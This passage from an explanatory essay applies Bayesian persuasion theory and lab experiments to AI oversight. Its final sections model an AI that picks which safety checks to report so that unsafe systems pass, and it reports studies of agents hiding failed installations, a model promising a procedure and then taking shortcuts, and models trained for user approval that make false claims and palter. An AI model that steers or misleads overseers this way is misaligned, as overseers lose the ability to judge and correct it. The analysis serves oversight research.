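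1 − Σₖ (1/2)ᵏ (4/5)ᵏ = 1 − Σₖ (2/5)ᵏ = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3,

which is the rate that a committed company would have chosen. Out of 300 products, 150 good ones and 50 bad ones produce a pass, so the posterior is exactly 3/4 and buyers adopt all 200. The company has no reason to show them anything else, because they treat any other disclosure as bad news.

The prosecutor could do the same. If he had the same chances of repeating a test in secret, he would choose one that implicates 3 in 11 innocent people instead of 3 in 7, and he would still get the usual 60 convictions.

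The meaning of a disclosed result now depends on what the sender might have left out. A buyer who doesn't suspect that the company repeated its test would take a single pass to mean a 5/6 probability that the product is good. If he needed 80% certainty, he would adopt, although the true probability is 75%. In another of Arieli and Stewart's examples, the sender's preferences depend on the state. She privately learns the truth from one of three tests, then shows the receiver one of the other two results. Her choice of which result to show lets him correctly conclude that one state is more likely, even though the result itself is more common in the other state.

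The product example requires that the company can always run a test. Under commitment, buyers adopt every good product. A company that sometimes has no test to show can't achieve this, and Arieli and Stewart prove that in a case like this one, any chance of having no test prevents the company from getting its commitment payoff.

### Why the conclusions differ

Dai and colleagues find that secret tests can leave the sender with only part of the commitment payoff, while Arieli and Stewart's main theorem shows that he gets all of it under much weaker conditions. Most of the difference comes from how the receiver may react to evidence she didn't expect.

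In the example with actions 0, 2 and 3, a sender with a secret test gains by proving that the state is good. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem uses an equilibrium concept that lets the receiver believe anything after a surprise, so she may respond to unexpected proof that the state is good by concluding that it is bad. If the sender expects this reaction, he has no reason to look for the proof, and the original plan survives. Dai and colleagues require the receiver to give zero probability to any state that the evidence rules out. She then has to accept the proof, and the plan fails.

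In their November 2026 revision, Arieli and Stewart add a version of their theorem with the stricter requirement. The sender still gets the commitment payoff if, whatever possibilities the evidence rules out, the receiver has a reasonable response that does not reward the sender for showing it. For a sender who cares only about the receiver's action, they find that this condition is equivalent to Dai and colleagues' requirement of credible beliefs. So the prosecutor and the company can get their full commitment payoffs under both papers' conditions, and the papers differ only on cases like the one with three actions. In those cases the stricter requirement seems right, because both models assume that nobody can forge evidence, and a receiver who knows this has no good reason to disbelieve a proof because it came as a surprise.

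### Where is commitment realistic?

Little objects more to where researchers use the commitment assumption than to the assumption itself. By his count, "Bayesian persuasion" had almost no Google Scholar results in 2012, but in 2021 it had nearly as many as "costly signaling", the older idea that some messages are easier for people with good news to send. He doubts that this popularity reflects how well the model fits politics. A candidate in a close race can't credibly promise not to exaggerate. Lobbyists spend most of their time with politicians who already agree with them, which suggests that shared interests make their claims believable. He adds that commitment helps only a sender who benefits from spreading out the receiver's beliefs, as when the receiver acts once her belief reaches a threshold. The sender must also have a good idea of where that threshold is.

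Little thinks the commitment assumption fits partisan and state-controlled media better, because their executives give general guidance on coverage long before they know what the news will be. The same argument applies to anything that fixes how reports will depend on the facts before the facts are known, such as a commissioned study or a language model with fixed weights. But partisan channels appear to shift their viewers' beliefs in one direction on average, which no sender can do to a Bayesian, with or without commitment. A simpler explanation is that viewers don't fully allow for the bias.

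Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the commitment assumption with examples, which seem stronger for some parts of commitment than for others. Medical research is a strong example of tests being publicly known. Major journals won't consider a randomised trial unless its organisers registered it before enrolling anyone, and drug companies must submit their trial designs to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance. When a software company offers a free trial version, the user sees both the test and its result.

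Disclosure is less certain, even where the law requires it, as it does of prosecutors under *Brady v. Maryland*. Dai and colleagues cite a study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, which found that only 40.9% of clinical trials whose results were legally due in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline. They also mention that Merck delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. They note that falsification is less common and usually brings harsher penalties. This supports their decision, and Arieli and Stewart's, to let the sender hide results but not invent them.

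Reputation can replace legal duties when the same sender reports repeatedly. Little cites models in which a sender who wants people to believe him in the future behaves almost as if he had committed to a rule, provided they learn something about his past accuracy. But concern for reputation can also distort reports. An expert who wants to look competent may tell people what they already believe, because they tend to doubt anyone who contradicts them.

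Little accepts that small failures of commitment are not a strong objection on their own. A sender who might sometimes cheat can compensate by announcing a stricter rule, as the prosecutor did when his credibility fell to 0.8. But the receiver has to know roughly how much cheating to expect, and this may be harder to arrange than the sender's good behaviour. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even when nothing binds the sender, their model still gives an upper limit on what he can gain.

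## How do people behave when the game is played for money?

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to know which reporting rule a sender chose, whether the sender kept to it, and what either side wanted. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the payoffs, show the receiver the sender's rule, and have a computer draw the report according to that rule. Few experimenters have done this. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) lists five laboratory studies and describes the evidence from outside the laboratory as "quite sparse".

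*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) is the study most relevant to the previous section, because it varies both how firmly the sender is committed and whether the sender can lie.

### One red ball and two blue ones

A computer draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones, so the prior probability of red is 1/3. The receiver guesses the ball's colour and earns $2 if she is right. Her threshold for guessing red is a probability of 1/2, so if she learns nothing she should guess blue. The sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red, whatever the ball's colour, and can report "red" or "blue" or leave the report blank.

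The sender starts each round by choosing a reporting rule with two sliders, one for each colour of ball. The sender then learns the ball's colour and can change what the rule does for that colour. The receiver sees the original rule and the report, but not the revision. The computer draws the report from the original rule with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the treatment, and otherwise uses the revision. Both players know this probability, and at 100% there is no revision stage. In half of the treatments the sender can report anything, while in the other half reports are verifiable, so the sender can't name the wrong colour but can always leave the report blank.

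Fréchette and colleagues recruited 384 New York University undergraduates for 24 sessions across these six treatments. Each student took part in one treatment, as either a sender or a receiver, and played 25 paid rounds with randomly changing partners. They saw the full outcome after every round and earned $36.55 on average. The results below come from the last ten rounds, after the students had time to learn the game.

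With full commitment and no restriction on reports, the sender does best by reporting every red ball and half of the blue balls as "red". A Bayesian receiver then guesses red two thirds of the time, compared with one third under full disclosure and never with no information. If reports are verifiable, the sender can get the same result by deliberately hiding good news, leaving the report blank for every red ball and half of the blue ones.

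To measure how much a sender reveals, Fréchette and colleagues calculate the correlation between the colour of the ball and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make after seeing the report. They use this hypothetical guess so that real receivers' mistakes don't affect the measure. The correlation is 1 if the reports reveal the colour and 0 if they never change the Bayesian's guess. Under the sender's best rule with full commitment it is 0.5, because the Bayesian guesses right for every red ball and half of the blue ones.

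The table gives the average correlation in each treatment, with the theoretical prediction in brackets.

| Reports | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | 0.00 (0) | 0.32 (0.50) | 0.34 (0.50) |
| Verifiable | 0.90 (1) | 0.85 (0.57) | 0.77 (0.50) |

With more commitment, senders reveal more when they can lie and less when they can't, as the theory predicts. A general taste for honesty could not explain this pattern, because it would give senders no reason to hide more as their commitment grows. But the changes are smaller than predicted. As commitment increases from 20% to 100%, the correlation rises by 68% of the predicted amount when senders can lie, and falls by only 26% of the predicted amount when they can't.

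The treatments with 80% commitment also show how the same senders behave with and without commitment. When senders could lie, the correlation fell from 0.43 for the rules they announced to 0.02 for their revisions. They had promised to report many of the blue balls as blue, but mostly reported them as red when they could revise. When reports were verifiable, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.99, because senders who had promised to leave the report blank for some red balls now preferred to prove that the ball was red.

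Part of the shortfall with unverifiable reports comes from the measure. A rule that reports slightly more than half of the blue balls as "red" leaves the posterior just under 1/2, so it scores 0 even though it is nearly as informative as the best rule. Fréchette and colleagues also compare the average posterior when the ball is red with the average when it is blue. With full commitment and unverifiable reports, these averages are 0.53 and 0.23, a difference of 0.30, which is slightly more than the 0.25 the theory predicts. With verifiable reports, the difference is 0.69, so senders reveal far too much by either measure.

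### Commitment blindness

The correlation is 0.77 when fully committed senders can't lie and 0.34 when they can, though in theory the ability to lie shouldn't matter. Fréchette and colleagues attribute most of this gap to "commitment blindness", where some senders choose their rule as if they weren't bound by it.

They looked for such senders in the treatments with 80% commitment, using an algorithm that sorts similar strategies into four groups. With unverifiable reports, 46% of the strategies were close to the predicted one. In another 30%, the sender reported "red" whatever the colour, both in the original rule and in the revision. Doing this in a rule that the receiver can see gives up the benefit of commitment, though it is natural in cheap talk. With verifiable reports, only 23% of the strategies were close to the prediction. In 33%, the sender proved the ball was red whenever it was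 and left the report blank when it was blue, again in both stages. A typical sender stayed in the same group more than 80% of the time, so these were not just occasional slips.

The same mistake therefore has opposite effects. It makes senders reveal nothing when they can lie and nearly everything when they can't.

Fréchette and colleagues' statistical model, which combines the observed groups of strategies with random mistakes by senders and receivers, reproduces 70% to 80% of the gap between predicted and observed behavior. Aversion to lying doesn't explain the gap, because it would make senders more informative in the treatments where they are less informative than predicted. Only 9% of the strategies with unverifiable reports looked mildly averse to lying. Generosity doesn't explain the gap either. A sender who always reports "red" gives the receiver no information and earns nothing if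 the receiver is rational, while a better rule would raise both players' earnings.

The experiment doesn't show why some senders don't respond to commitment. They may not have understood that the rule would bind them, or they may have misjudged the receivers. They may have decided what they would report once they saw the ball, then copied that into the rule. The difficulty of the task seems to be part of the reason. In an extra treatment with 70 students, Fréchette and colleagues removed the blank report, which is unnecessary when senders can lie, and the correlation under full commitment rose from 0.34 to 0.41.

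### How receivers respond

A Bayesian receiver guesses red whenever her posterior probability of red is at least 1/2. Real receivers follow the posterior much less closely. The *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (2022) reports that in the treatment without blanks, receivers guessed red 57% of the time when the posterior was above 1/2 and 11% of the time when it was below. The name of the report also affected their guesses. When the posterior was at least 1/2, they guessed red 62% of the time after a report of "red" and 38% of the time after a report of "blue", although the name adds nothing to the posterior. Some guessed blue even when the rule and the report together proved that the ball was red.

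Individual receivers were more consistent than these averages suggest. Most behaved as if they had a personal threshold, guessing red above it and blue below it. In the same treatment, a single threshold for each receiver could explain every guess for 46% of receivers, and more than 80% of guesses for 89% of them. But only a quarter had a threshold within five percentage points of what the same method would estimate for a Bayesian. The others required either too much evidence or too little.

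Receivers also responded to how firmly the sender was committed. With full commitment and unverifiable reports, they guessed red 40 percentage points more often after a "red" report when the announced rule implied a posterior probability of red above 1/2 than when it implied one below. With 20% commitment the difference was only 6 points, which makes sense because the report had probably not come from the announced rule.

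Because thresholds vary, the textbook rule is too aggressive for real receivers. Suppose the sender always reports a red ball as "red" and misreports just enough blue balls to leave the receiver with a posterior of m. With a prior of p, the report "red" then appears with probability p/m. If a share c(m) of receivers guess red at that posterior, the sender succeeds with probability

p × c(m)/m,

ignoring the few who guess red after a report of "blue". For Bayesian receivers, c(m) jumps from 0 to 1 at m = 1/2, so the sender stops there. For real receivers it rises gradually, and the sender should keep making the report more convincing for as long as c(m) grows proportionally faster than m.

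Fréchette and colleagues estimate that the best rule against their typical receiver has a correlation of 0.60 when reports are unverifiable and 0.75 when they are verifiable. With unverifiable reports, the sender would misreport about 37% of blue balls as red instead of 50%, giving a receiver who sees a red report a posterior of about 0.57 that the ball is red. With verifiable reports, the sender would leave the report blank for every red ball and about 21% of blue ones, so the posterior after a blank report would be about 0.71.

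Both rules earn the sender more than full disclosure, which in turn earns more than revealing nothing. So a sender can still profit from steering real receivers, though choosing exactly the right rule matters less than it would with Bayesian receivers.

The receivers' mistakes also waste some of the information the senders reveal. With full commitment, the correlation between the colour and the receivers' guesses was only 0.22 when reports were unverifiable and 0.68 when they were verifiable.

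### A receiver who is harder to persuade

A higher threshold should force the sender to offer stronger evidence, as it did with the judge. Fréchette and colleagues tested this with 72 more students, under full commitment and with unverifiable reports. Receivers still earned $2 for correctly guessing blue but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, which raised their threshold from 1/2 to 3/4. Senders earned $3 instead of $2 for a guess of red, which kept their expected equilibrium earnings the same.

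The sender's best rule now misreports only one blue ball in six. The correlations were no longer comparable because the receiver's payoffs had changed, so Fréchette and colleagues used the difference between the average posteriors for red and blue balls. This difference rose from 0.30 to 0.42, whereas the theory predicts a rise from 0.25 to 0.63. Many senders came close to the new best rule. A smaller group chose a rule that would have been about right for the old threshold but was not convincing enough for the new one.

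A more demanding receiver does get more information, but the increase is only about a third of the predicted size. This result also makes it less likely that senders found the game too complicated, because the task is equally complicated at both thresholds and they still adjusted in the right direction.

### Simpler choices and more practice

In *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, Nguyen (2017) let senders build the rule by hand. Each sender had two red cards and three blue ones and put each card into a red or a blue envelope. The computer picked one envelope at random. The receiver saw how the sender had filled the envelopes and the colour of the chosen one, and earned money for correctly guessing the colour of the card inside. The sender earned money if the receiver guessed red.

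The sender's best plan is to put both red cards and one blue card into red envelopes. The computer then picks a red envelope 60% of the time, and the card inside is red with probability 2/3. Adding a second blue card would raise the 60% to 80%, but leave the receiver indifferent between guessing red and blue. The sender gains from this only if an indifferent receiver guesses red more than three quarters of the time.

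In pilot sessions with six possible strategies and 16 paid rounds, senders seemed to choose at random. Nguyen then cut the number of strategies to four, extended the game to 80 paid rounds and showed players the average payoff from each strategy. These longer sessions had 84 participants, and by the end about 70% of senders were choosing the best strategy. Receivers had been easier to predict from the start, and in the longer sessions their behavior matched the theory in 91% of rounds.

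In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) limited the sender's choice to three "detectors". They compared games with one and two senders, and 92 students at the University of Arizona played the one-sender version. The urn held three red balls and seven blue ones, so the prior was 0.3, as in the prosecutor example. One detector always revealed the colour, one revealed nothing, and the third signalled red for every red ball and for 20% of blue ones. The third detector signals red 44% of the time, and the ball is then red with probability 0.68.

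Senders chose the noisy detector 66% of the time, and 70% of the time in the last ten of the 30 rounds. They chose full disclosure about a quarter of the time. When the noisy detector signalled red, receivers guessed red in about 86% of cases. Across all rounds, 86% of receivers' guesses were right, compared with the 70% they could have achieved by always guessing blue. Unlike the judge in the prosecutor example, these receivers gained from the sender's information, partly because the available detectors didn't let a sender make them completely indifferent between guessing red and blue.

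These results look much better for the theory than those of Fréchette and colleagues, but the senders also had an easier job. Picking the best of three or four options is a weaker test than finding the best rule with sliders, and Nguyen also showed senders the average results.

*Incentives or Persuasion?* (Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov, 2019) compared persuasion with payment. The two methods are parallel in theory, but senders did better by choosing the receiver's information than by offering money, and receivers were more demanding when offered money. Fréchette and colleagues note that the design was very simple and built in some of the equilibrium behaviour, which may be why senders came close to the predicted strategy on average.

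### Do receivers mind being steered?

Real people might punish a sender for choosing a self-serving rule, though a Bayesian receiver has no reason to. Au and Li tested this in 2018 by having senders choose the receiver's posteriors directly, so that neither side had to apply Bayes's rule. Receivers still responded less to the reports than the standard theory predicts. According to Wu and Ye, Au and Li attribute this to reciprocity. A receiver who thinks the sender has been stingy with information may ignore the recommendation, even if doing so leaves her worse off.

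*Persuading an audience* (Ziegler, 2023) reports two experiments in which receivers followed human senders' recommendations only slightly less often than a computer's. Each sender faced two receivers, who each decided whether to invest. Investing paid off only if the economy was good, which had a probability of one half. The sender's rule always recommended investing in a good economy and sometimes did so in a bad one. In the first experiment, a computer used rules that Ziegler had fixed in advance. In the second, human senders chose among the same rules and earned money for each investment.

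When following a recommendation was the best response in theory, receivers followed it 78% to 90% of the time, depending on how aggressively the rule recommended investment. Some rules were so aggressive that both receivers would lose on average if they always obeyed, yet receivers still followed those recommendations 66% of the time. The guarantee that a Bayesian can't expect to lose by listening therefore gives real receivers limited protection.

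The median human sender chose the rule that was best for the sender in theory. Senders who chose a different rule tended to be too aggressive because they underestimated how strongly receivers would react.

Receivers did object when a rule gave one of them private advice to invest in a bad economy and gave the other advice not to. Those misled in this way invested less afterwards, but those who had received the same bad advice publicly, along with the other receiver, did not.

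### Making true reports hard to read

In all of these experiments, receivers see the sender's rule in a form they can use. A sender may also influence them by making accurate information hard to understand. In *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), senders had to report what they knew truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose complicated reports more than half the time and earned more by doing so. These senders had made no commitment, but Fréchette and colleagues cite a 2020 working paper by de Clippel and Rozen that found senders also obfuscate deliberately under full commitment.

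*Persuasion Bias in Science* reports another experiment, in which a researcher could use private information to select a sample before an evaluator decided whether to approve the result. The researchers behaved as the theory predicts and always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample, but the evaluators departed significantly from the theory.

Senders can also be wrong about what persuades people. In *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) had senders record true and false video messages about news events. The senders expected viewers to find the true messages more believable, but viewers did not. Most senders who had to persuade someone told the truth even when they were paid to lie, while most who didn't have to persuade anyone lied. These senders weren't bound to a rule, but they misjudged how their audience would react. Ziegler found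 a similar mistake, which may also lie behind commitment blindness.

### Would a more capable sender do better?

The experiments support the theory's main claims about direction. People use commitment to steer others, receivers mostly go along, and both sides react when the terms change. But many senders do much worse than they could. No sender more capable than a human participant chose the rule in these experiments, so we can only infer whether such a sender would also fall short.

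There are good reasons to expect that it wouldn't. Most of the shortfall seems to arise because senders struggle to work out the best rule, not because they are reluctant to use it. It shrinks when the choice is simpler and when senders have more practice and feedback. The calculation that many students get wrong is a very small linear programme, which software can solve at once. A capable sender could also use receivers' past choices to estimate how they respond, as Fréchette and colleagues did, and leave whatever margin works best. Ziegler's computerised senders come closest to a direct test, and receivers usually followed their recommendations when the theory predicted they should.

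A more capable sender could leave the receiver with more information. In the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, a sender who responded perfectly to the typical receiver would raise the correlation from 0.34 to 0.60 when lying is possible, and lower it only from 0.77 to 0.75 when it isn't. The researchers see the large gap between these treatments as a reason to make misreporting harder. That reason would be weaker if senders made no mistakes, because the gap would fall from 0.43 to 0.15.

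The danger is greater if the sender can adapt the rule to each receiver. A receiver who guesses red whenever her posterior reaches 0.4 is as easy to exploit as the judge who overreacted to evidence. If the prior probability of red is 1/3, a sender who knew her threshold could choose a rule that makes her guess correctly only half the time, while she would be right two thirds of the time if she always guessed blue.

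## Why does fixing an AI's reporting rule in advance not remove its influence?

An overseer who worries that an AI will slant its reports might require it to announce in advance how it will test a system and report the results, and then to follow that procedure. This prevents some serious abuses, but it also puts the AI in the prosecutor's position, because the AI can choose the procedure for its effect on the decision.

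### Who is the sender?

Suppose an AI writes software, and a human overseer decides whether to run each program or shut it down. The overseer is the receiver, her decision is the action, and the state is whether the program is safe. The sender is whoever determines how the reports depend on the state. This could be the AI itself, if it picks the tests, or the company that trained it. Collina and colleagues mostly treat the companies as the senders, though they add that the designers could themselves be AIs. A training process can also be the sender, even without having any goals, if it keeps some ways of reporting and discards others according to how people respond.

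No court compels an AI to report its results, so it is less obvious what commits it to a reporting rule. For Collina and colleagues, the commitment comes from the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Fixing the weights and deploying the model settles how it would continue any conversation. As in the courtroom, the user learns the rule before a particular case arises.

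Fixed weights ensure that the same conversation will get answers with the same probabilities tomorrow. But the prosecutor's judge also knew what the probabilities were, and the overseer still has to find out. Collina and colleagues suggest that she knows the rule indirectly, from which product she is using and how it has responded to her and to others. That may not be enough to distinguish similar rules. If one rule passes an unsafe system one time in six and another passes it one time in four, she can expect 10 passes from 60 unsafe systems under the first and 15 under the second, and chance alone typically moves such counts by about 3. She also has to find out which systems were unsafe.

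A sender can adapt to a receiver who infers the reporting rule from samples. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies how to find rules that work well with such receivers. In its safety example, the improved rule uses fewer kinds of report than the standard optimum and makes the receiver's best action more distinct.

Asking the AI to describe its procedure does not reliably reveal the rule it follows. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told AI assistants to open files one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten trials but took a shortcut each time. Fixing the weights does not prevent this, because the rule they fix can include promising to follow a procedure and then not following it.

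### A safety test with one check missing

Suppose the overseer lets a system run only if it is safe with probability 0.8 or more, which is the right threshold if running an unsafe system is four times as bad for her as shutting down a safe one. The prior probability that a system is safe is 0.4, so of 100 systems, 40 are safe and 60 are not. Each unsafe system has exactly one of six equally common flaws, and there is a perfectly reliable check for each flaw. The AI wants its systems to run. It decides which checks to include, tells the overseer, and reports every result truthfully.

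With no checks, the overseer shuts everything down. With all six checks, which is full disclosure, she runs only the 40 safe systems. If the AI leaves out one check, the 40 safe systems still pass, and so do the 10 unsafe ones that only that check would catch. Exactly 80% of the 50 systems that pass are safe, so she runs all 50. Leaving out a second check would let 10 more unsafe systems pass and lower the share of safe ones to 67%, so she would run none.

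The AI therefore leaves out one check, and its systems run 50% of the time, compared with 40% under full disclosure and 0% with no report. This is the optimal rule from the general formula, which passes every safe system and one in six unsafe systems. The AI can follow this rule simply by omitting a check, whereas the courtroom example seemed contrived because the investigation had to implicate exactly three in seven innocent people.

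Like the judge, the overseer is no better off with the report than without it, because the harm from the 10 unsafe systems equals the benefit from the 40 safe ones.

Suppose the AI's record improves and the prior rises to 0.85. The overseer now runs every system by default, so the AI's best rule is one that reveals nothing, such as a test that no system can fail. All 100 systems run, whereas only 85 would run under full disclosure. The overseer makes the same decisions as it would with no information, but 15 systems run that full disclosure would have stopped, and no report looks suspicious.

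The AI's best rule becomes less informative as the prior rises:

| Prior probability of safety | Unsafe systems that pass | Systems running, per 100 | Systems running under full disclosure, per 100 | Unsafe systems running, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16.7% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 37.5% | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 93.75 | 75 | 18.75 |
| 0.85 | 100% | 100 | 85 | 15 |

Under the AI's best rule, the number of unsafe systems running rises in proportion to the prior below the threshold, because every four additional safe systems let the AI get one more unsafe system into operation. Increasing the share of safe systems can therefore lead to more unsafe ones running, up to a peak of 20 in 100 when the prior reaches 0.8.

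### True, fixed and disinterested

An overseer might want three properties that are easy to confuse: each report is true, the rule is fixed before anyone knows the facts, and whoever chose the rule did so without regard to its effect on the decision. The safety test has the first two but lacks the third.

With the prior at 0.4, different ways of choosing the checks give these results:

| How the checks are chosen | Reports true? | Rule fixed? | Chosen without regard to the decision? | Systems running, per 100 | Unsafe systems running, per 100 |
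|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral engineer includes all six | Yes | Yes | Yes | 40 | 0 |
| A neutral engineer leaves out one in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | 50 | 10 |
| The AI leaves out the same one in advance | Yes | Yes | No | 50 | 10 |
| The AI leaves out whichever check the system would fail, and the overseer thinks the omission is random | Yes | No | No | 100 | 60 |
| The same, but the overseer knows | Yes | No | No | 0 | 0 |

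The second and third rows have the same numbers because they use the same rule. Like the judge, an overseer who knows the rule has no reason to discount a pass because of the motive behind the rule. But the motive is relevant to whether she could have had a better test. The engineer may have dropped the sixth check because it was too expensive to run, while the AI dropped it because it would have caught ten systems.

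Records of past decisions can't show who was responsible either. In *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, the economist Jeffrey Mensch works out the conditions under which such records are consistent with an unseen sender having chosen the receiver's information for its own benefit. To check them, an analyst has to know the receiver's preferences and how often she made each choice in each state. Records that fail the conditions rule out such a sender. If the records meet them, steering is possible, but the neutral engineer would have left the same records as the AI.

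The last two rows show what fixing the rule achieves. An AI that sees each system's flaw first can leave out the one check that would have caught it. Every system then passes its five checks, and every report is true. If the overseer believes that the omitted check was picked at random, she runs all 60 unsafe systems, and fixing the rule would have cut that number to 10. If she knows what the AI is doing, a pass means nothing to her and she runs none, so a fixed rule helps the AI too. (This assumes the AI cannot run further tests in secret and hide the failures, which would bring back some of the tailoring.)

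A fixed and known rule also keeps the overseer's beliefs accurate on average, as it did the judge's. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove that a human who knows an AI's policy and how their shared environment works can form calibrated beliefs, meaning that 80% of the things she considers 80% likely are true. This holds even when the AI restricts what she can observe, and even when its policy changes between rounds, provided she knows how it changes. Emmons and colleagues call such restrictions "interference" rather than "deception" because they leave her more uncertain but still calibrated. The overseer in the example is calibrated too, and 10 of the 50 systems she runs are still unsafe.

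Yachbes and Tardos calculate how little a calibrated human may gain from an AI's reports. In their model, the AI knows the answers to several yes-or-no questions. The human wants to guess as many as possible correctly, while the AI wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the answers are independent, the reporting rule that best serves the AI gives her no more correct guesses on average than she would get alone. Suppose she has to judge whether each of ten components is ready, and each is ready with probability 0.3. Without help, she guesses "no" for all ten and gets seven right on average. With the AI's reports, she guesses "yes" for six on average and still gets an average of seven right.

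When the answers are correlated, the human can do better, because the AI can't always exploit each question separately. But Yachbes and Tardos prove that the AI's best rule never removes more than half of the mistakes she would have made alone, so in this example she could expect at most 8.5 correct answers. Their proof uses a rule that is always available to the AI, which is to draw a decoy set of answers at random from the prior and show her both the decoy and the real set, without saying which is real. She finds the two equally likely, so she is willing to guess "yes" wherever either set has a "yes". The AI's best rule must get at least as many "yes" guesses from her as this one does, and each false "yes" is a mistake.

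### Selection by approval

A reporting rule can have this influence even if the AI doesn't understand how it works. Suppose a developer tries several versions of the AI, each of which omits a fixed number of checks, and keeps the version whose systems overseers approve most often. The version that omits none gets 40 approvals per 100 systems, the version that omits one gets 50, and versions that omit two or more get none. The developer keeps the version that omits one, even though no version had information about the threshold or any goal, and the developer may never notice the omission.

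This is an inference from the model, and it depends on overseers judging each version by its own rule. If they can't tell the versions apart, they will give every pass the same weight, based on how reliable passes are on average. A version that omits all six checks then gets all 100 of its systems approved, as long as passes still persuade overseers. Selection favours that version until passes become so unreliable that overseers ignore them, a result that resembles cheap talk. So approval selects the persuasive rule only if overseers know which rule each version follows, for example from a separate audit of each one.

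The closest published analysis concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models on people's judgments of their outputs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the people giving feedback see only part of what the AI did, and proves that training then favours whatever looks best to them. In one example, an agent installs software and a human evaluator reads the log. A failed installation produces an error message, but the agent can add a command that suppresses it. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a log with no message, training teaches the agent to hide its failures. More generally, when the behaviour that looks best isn't actually the best, it must make evaluators overestimate it more than they would the best behaviour, or sacrifice real performance to reassure them, or both, whether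 or not the AI intends it.

These evaluators don't know the agent's policy. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues consider an evaluator who knows it exactly and reasons as a perfect Bayesian, an assumption they call unrealistic. The problem then disappears, because on average she values each policy correctly.

That is consistent with the safety example, where the AI gains by leaving out a check even though the overseer knows the rule, because the two cases use different kinds of feedback. The evaluator in the appendix responds to expected value, and no choice of rule can change the average of a Bayesian's expectations. If the overseer scored each system by its probability of being safe, the average score would be 0.4 with either the complete set of checks or the set with one missing. When she can answer only yes or no, the approval rate is 0.4 with the complete set and 0.5 with the incomplete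 one. An AI trained on approvals can therefore gain from the choice of rule even when its overseer is fully informed and perfectly rational.

This kind of trial and error can continue after deployment. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a sender that does not initially know how the receiver's private evidence depends on the state. In each round, the sender publicly commits to a rule and the receiver acts, after which the sender can change the rule. The goal is an algorithm whose average shortfall from the best possible rule shrinks to zero over time. A developer who regularly retrains a model on overseers' decisions could unintentionally start a similar process.

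### Can't the developer just penalise withholding?

A judge cannot change what the prosecutor wants, but developers choose what to reward an AI for. They could penalise it heavily for withholding any information, and the Bayesian persuasion model would then seem to have little relevance to AI.

This works well when someone can detect the omission. In the safety example, the AI gains 10 approvals per 100 systems by leaving out a check. If spot checks expose the omission in 5% of cases, a penalty worth more than two approvals per exposure outweighs that gain.

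But the AI in the example reported every result it had, and never checked for the sixth flaw. To penalise it for that, the developer would have to know that a sixth check was possible, and if she knew that, she could have required it from the start. The problem remains for checks that the AI could think of and the developer could not, and such checks are likely to become more common as AIs become more capable than the people overseeing them.

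The developer could instead reward the AI for how accurate the overseer's beliefs are. The AI's expected payoff would then be convex in those beliefs, and Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that a sender with a convex payoff discloses everything. For this to work, someone has to find out later which systems were safe, including the ones that never ran. The AI also has to end up wanting what the developer rewarded. Collina and colleagues consider AIs whose designers aimed for perfect alignment and missed because the task is hard.

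### What if nobody can list the states?

A real overseer can't write down every way a system might be unsafe, let alone give each one a probability. This is a strong objection to using the model for exact predictions, such as that a real AI will let through one unsafe system in six.

This objection is weaker against the argument itself. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the state need not be a full description of the world. It can be the result of the most informative investigation the sender could carry out, in which case choosing a rule means choosing how precisely to report that result. The example needs only the probability that the system is safe, because the decision is whether to run it or shut it down.

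An overseer who can't list the flaws may be worse off than in the model. Suppose she has heard of only three of the six flaws and assumes that any system that passes those three checks is safe. The AI can include only those checks in its reporting rule and let 30 unsafe systems through. She then runs 70 systems, 43% of them unsafe, a much higher share than the AI could achieve if she understood the rule. Her best protection would be to notice that 70% of systems are passing when she expected only 40% to be safe. If she were judging one important system instead of a hundred, she would have no pass rate to check.

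### Isn't lying the larger problem?

The model assumes that reports follow the rule, and getting AIs to tell the truth may be much harder than getting them to choose good tests. Lying also does more damage than choosing bad tests if the overseer trusts the reports. If an AI could call every system safe and be believed, all 60 unsafe systems would run, six times as many as with the missing check.

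Training an AI on user approval can encourage both false claims and misleading true ones. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested small language models that acted as shopping assistants, before and after training for user satisfaction. When a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, one model, Llama-3-8b, claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% of the time after. Paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements, also became much more common.

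Liang and colleagues then estimated how much each type of misleading language lowered the value of shoppers' choices. Before training, paltering and unsupported claims were about equally harmful. After training, the estimated harm from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89, while the harm from unsupported claims hardly changed (0.58 to 0.53). These shoppers didn't know the assistant's rule, so the experiment doesn't test Bayesian persuasion. It does suggest that eliminating false statements would still leave a serious problem.

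In the safety example, if the AI had to report truthfully and commit to its checks in advance, the number of unsafe systems running would fall from 60 to 10. The remaining danger would be harder to find, because an auditor looking for false reports would find none.

### What the argument needs

The rule steers the overseer only if the AI, or whoever is acting through it, has a large enough stake in the decision compared with its concern for her. The prosecutor switched to full disclosure once he gave the judge's payoff more weight than a conviction. If the overseer gains 1 from running a safe system and loses 4 from running an unsafe one, the AI includes all six checks once it gives her payoff more than a quarter of the weight it gives to having a system run. Her loss from an unsafe system is so large that even a modest concern for her interests makes the AI fully informative.

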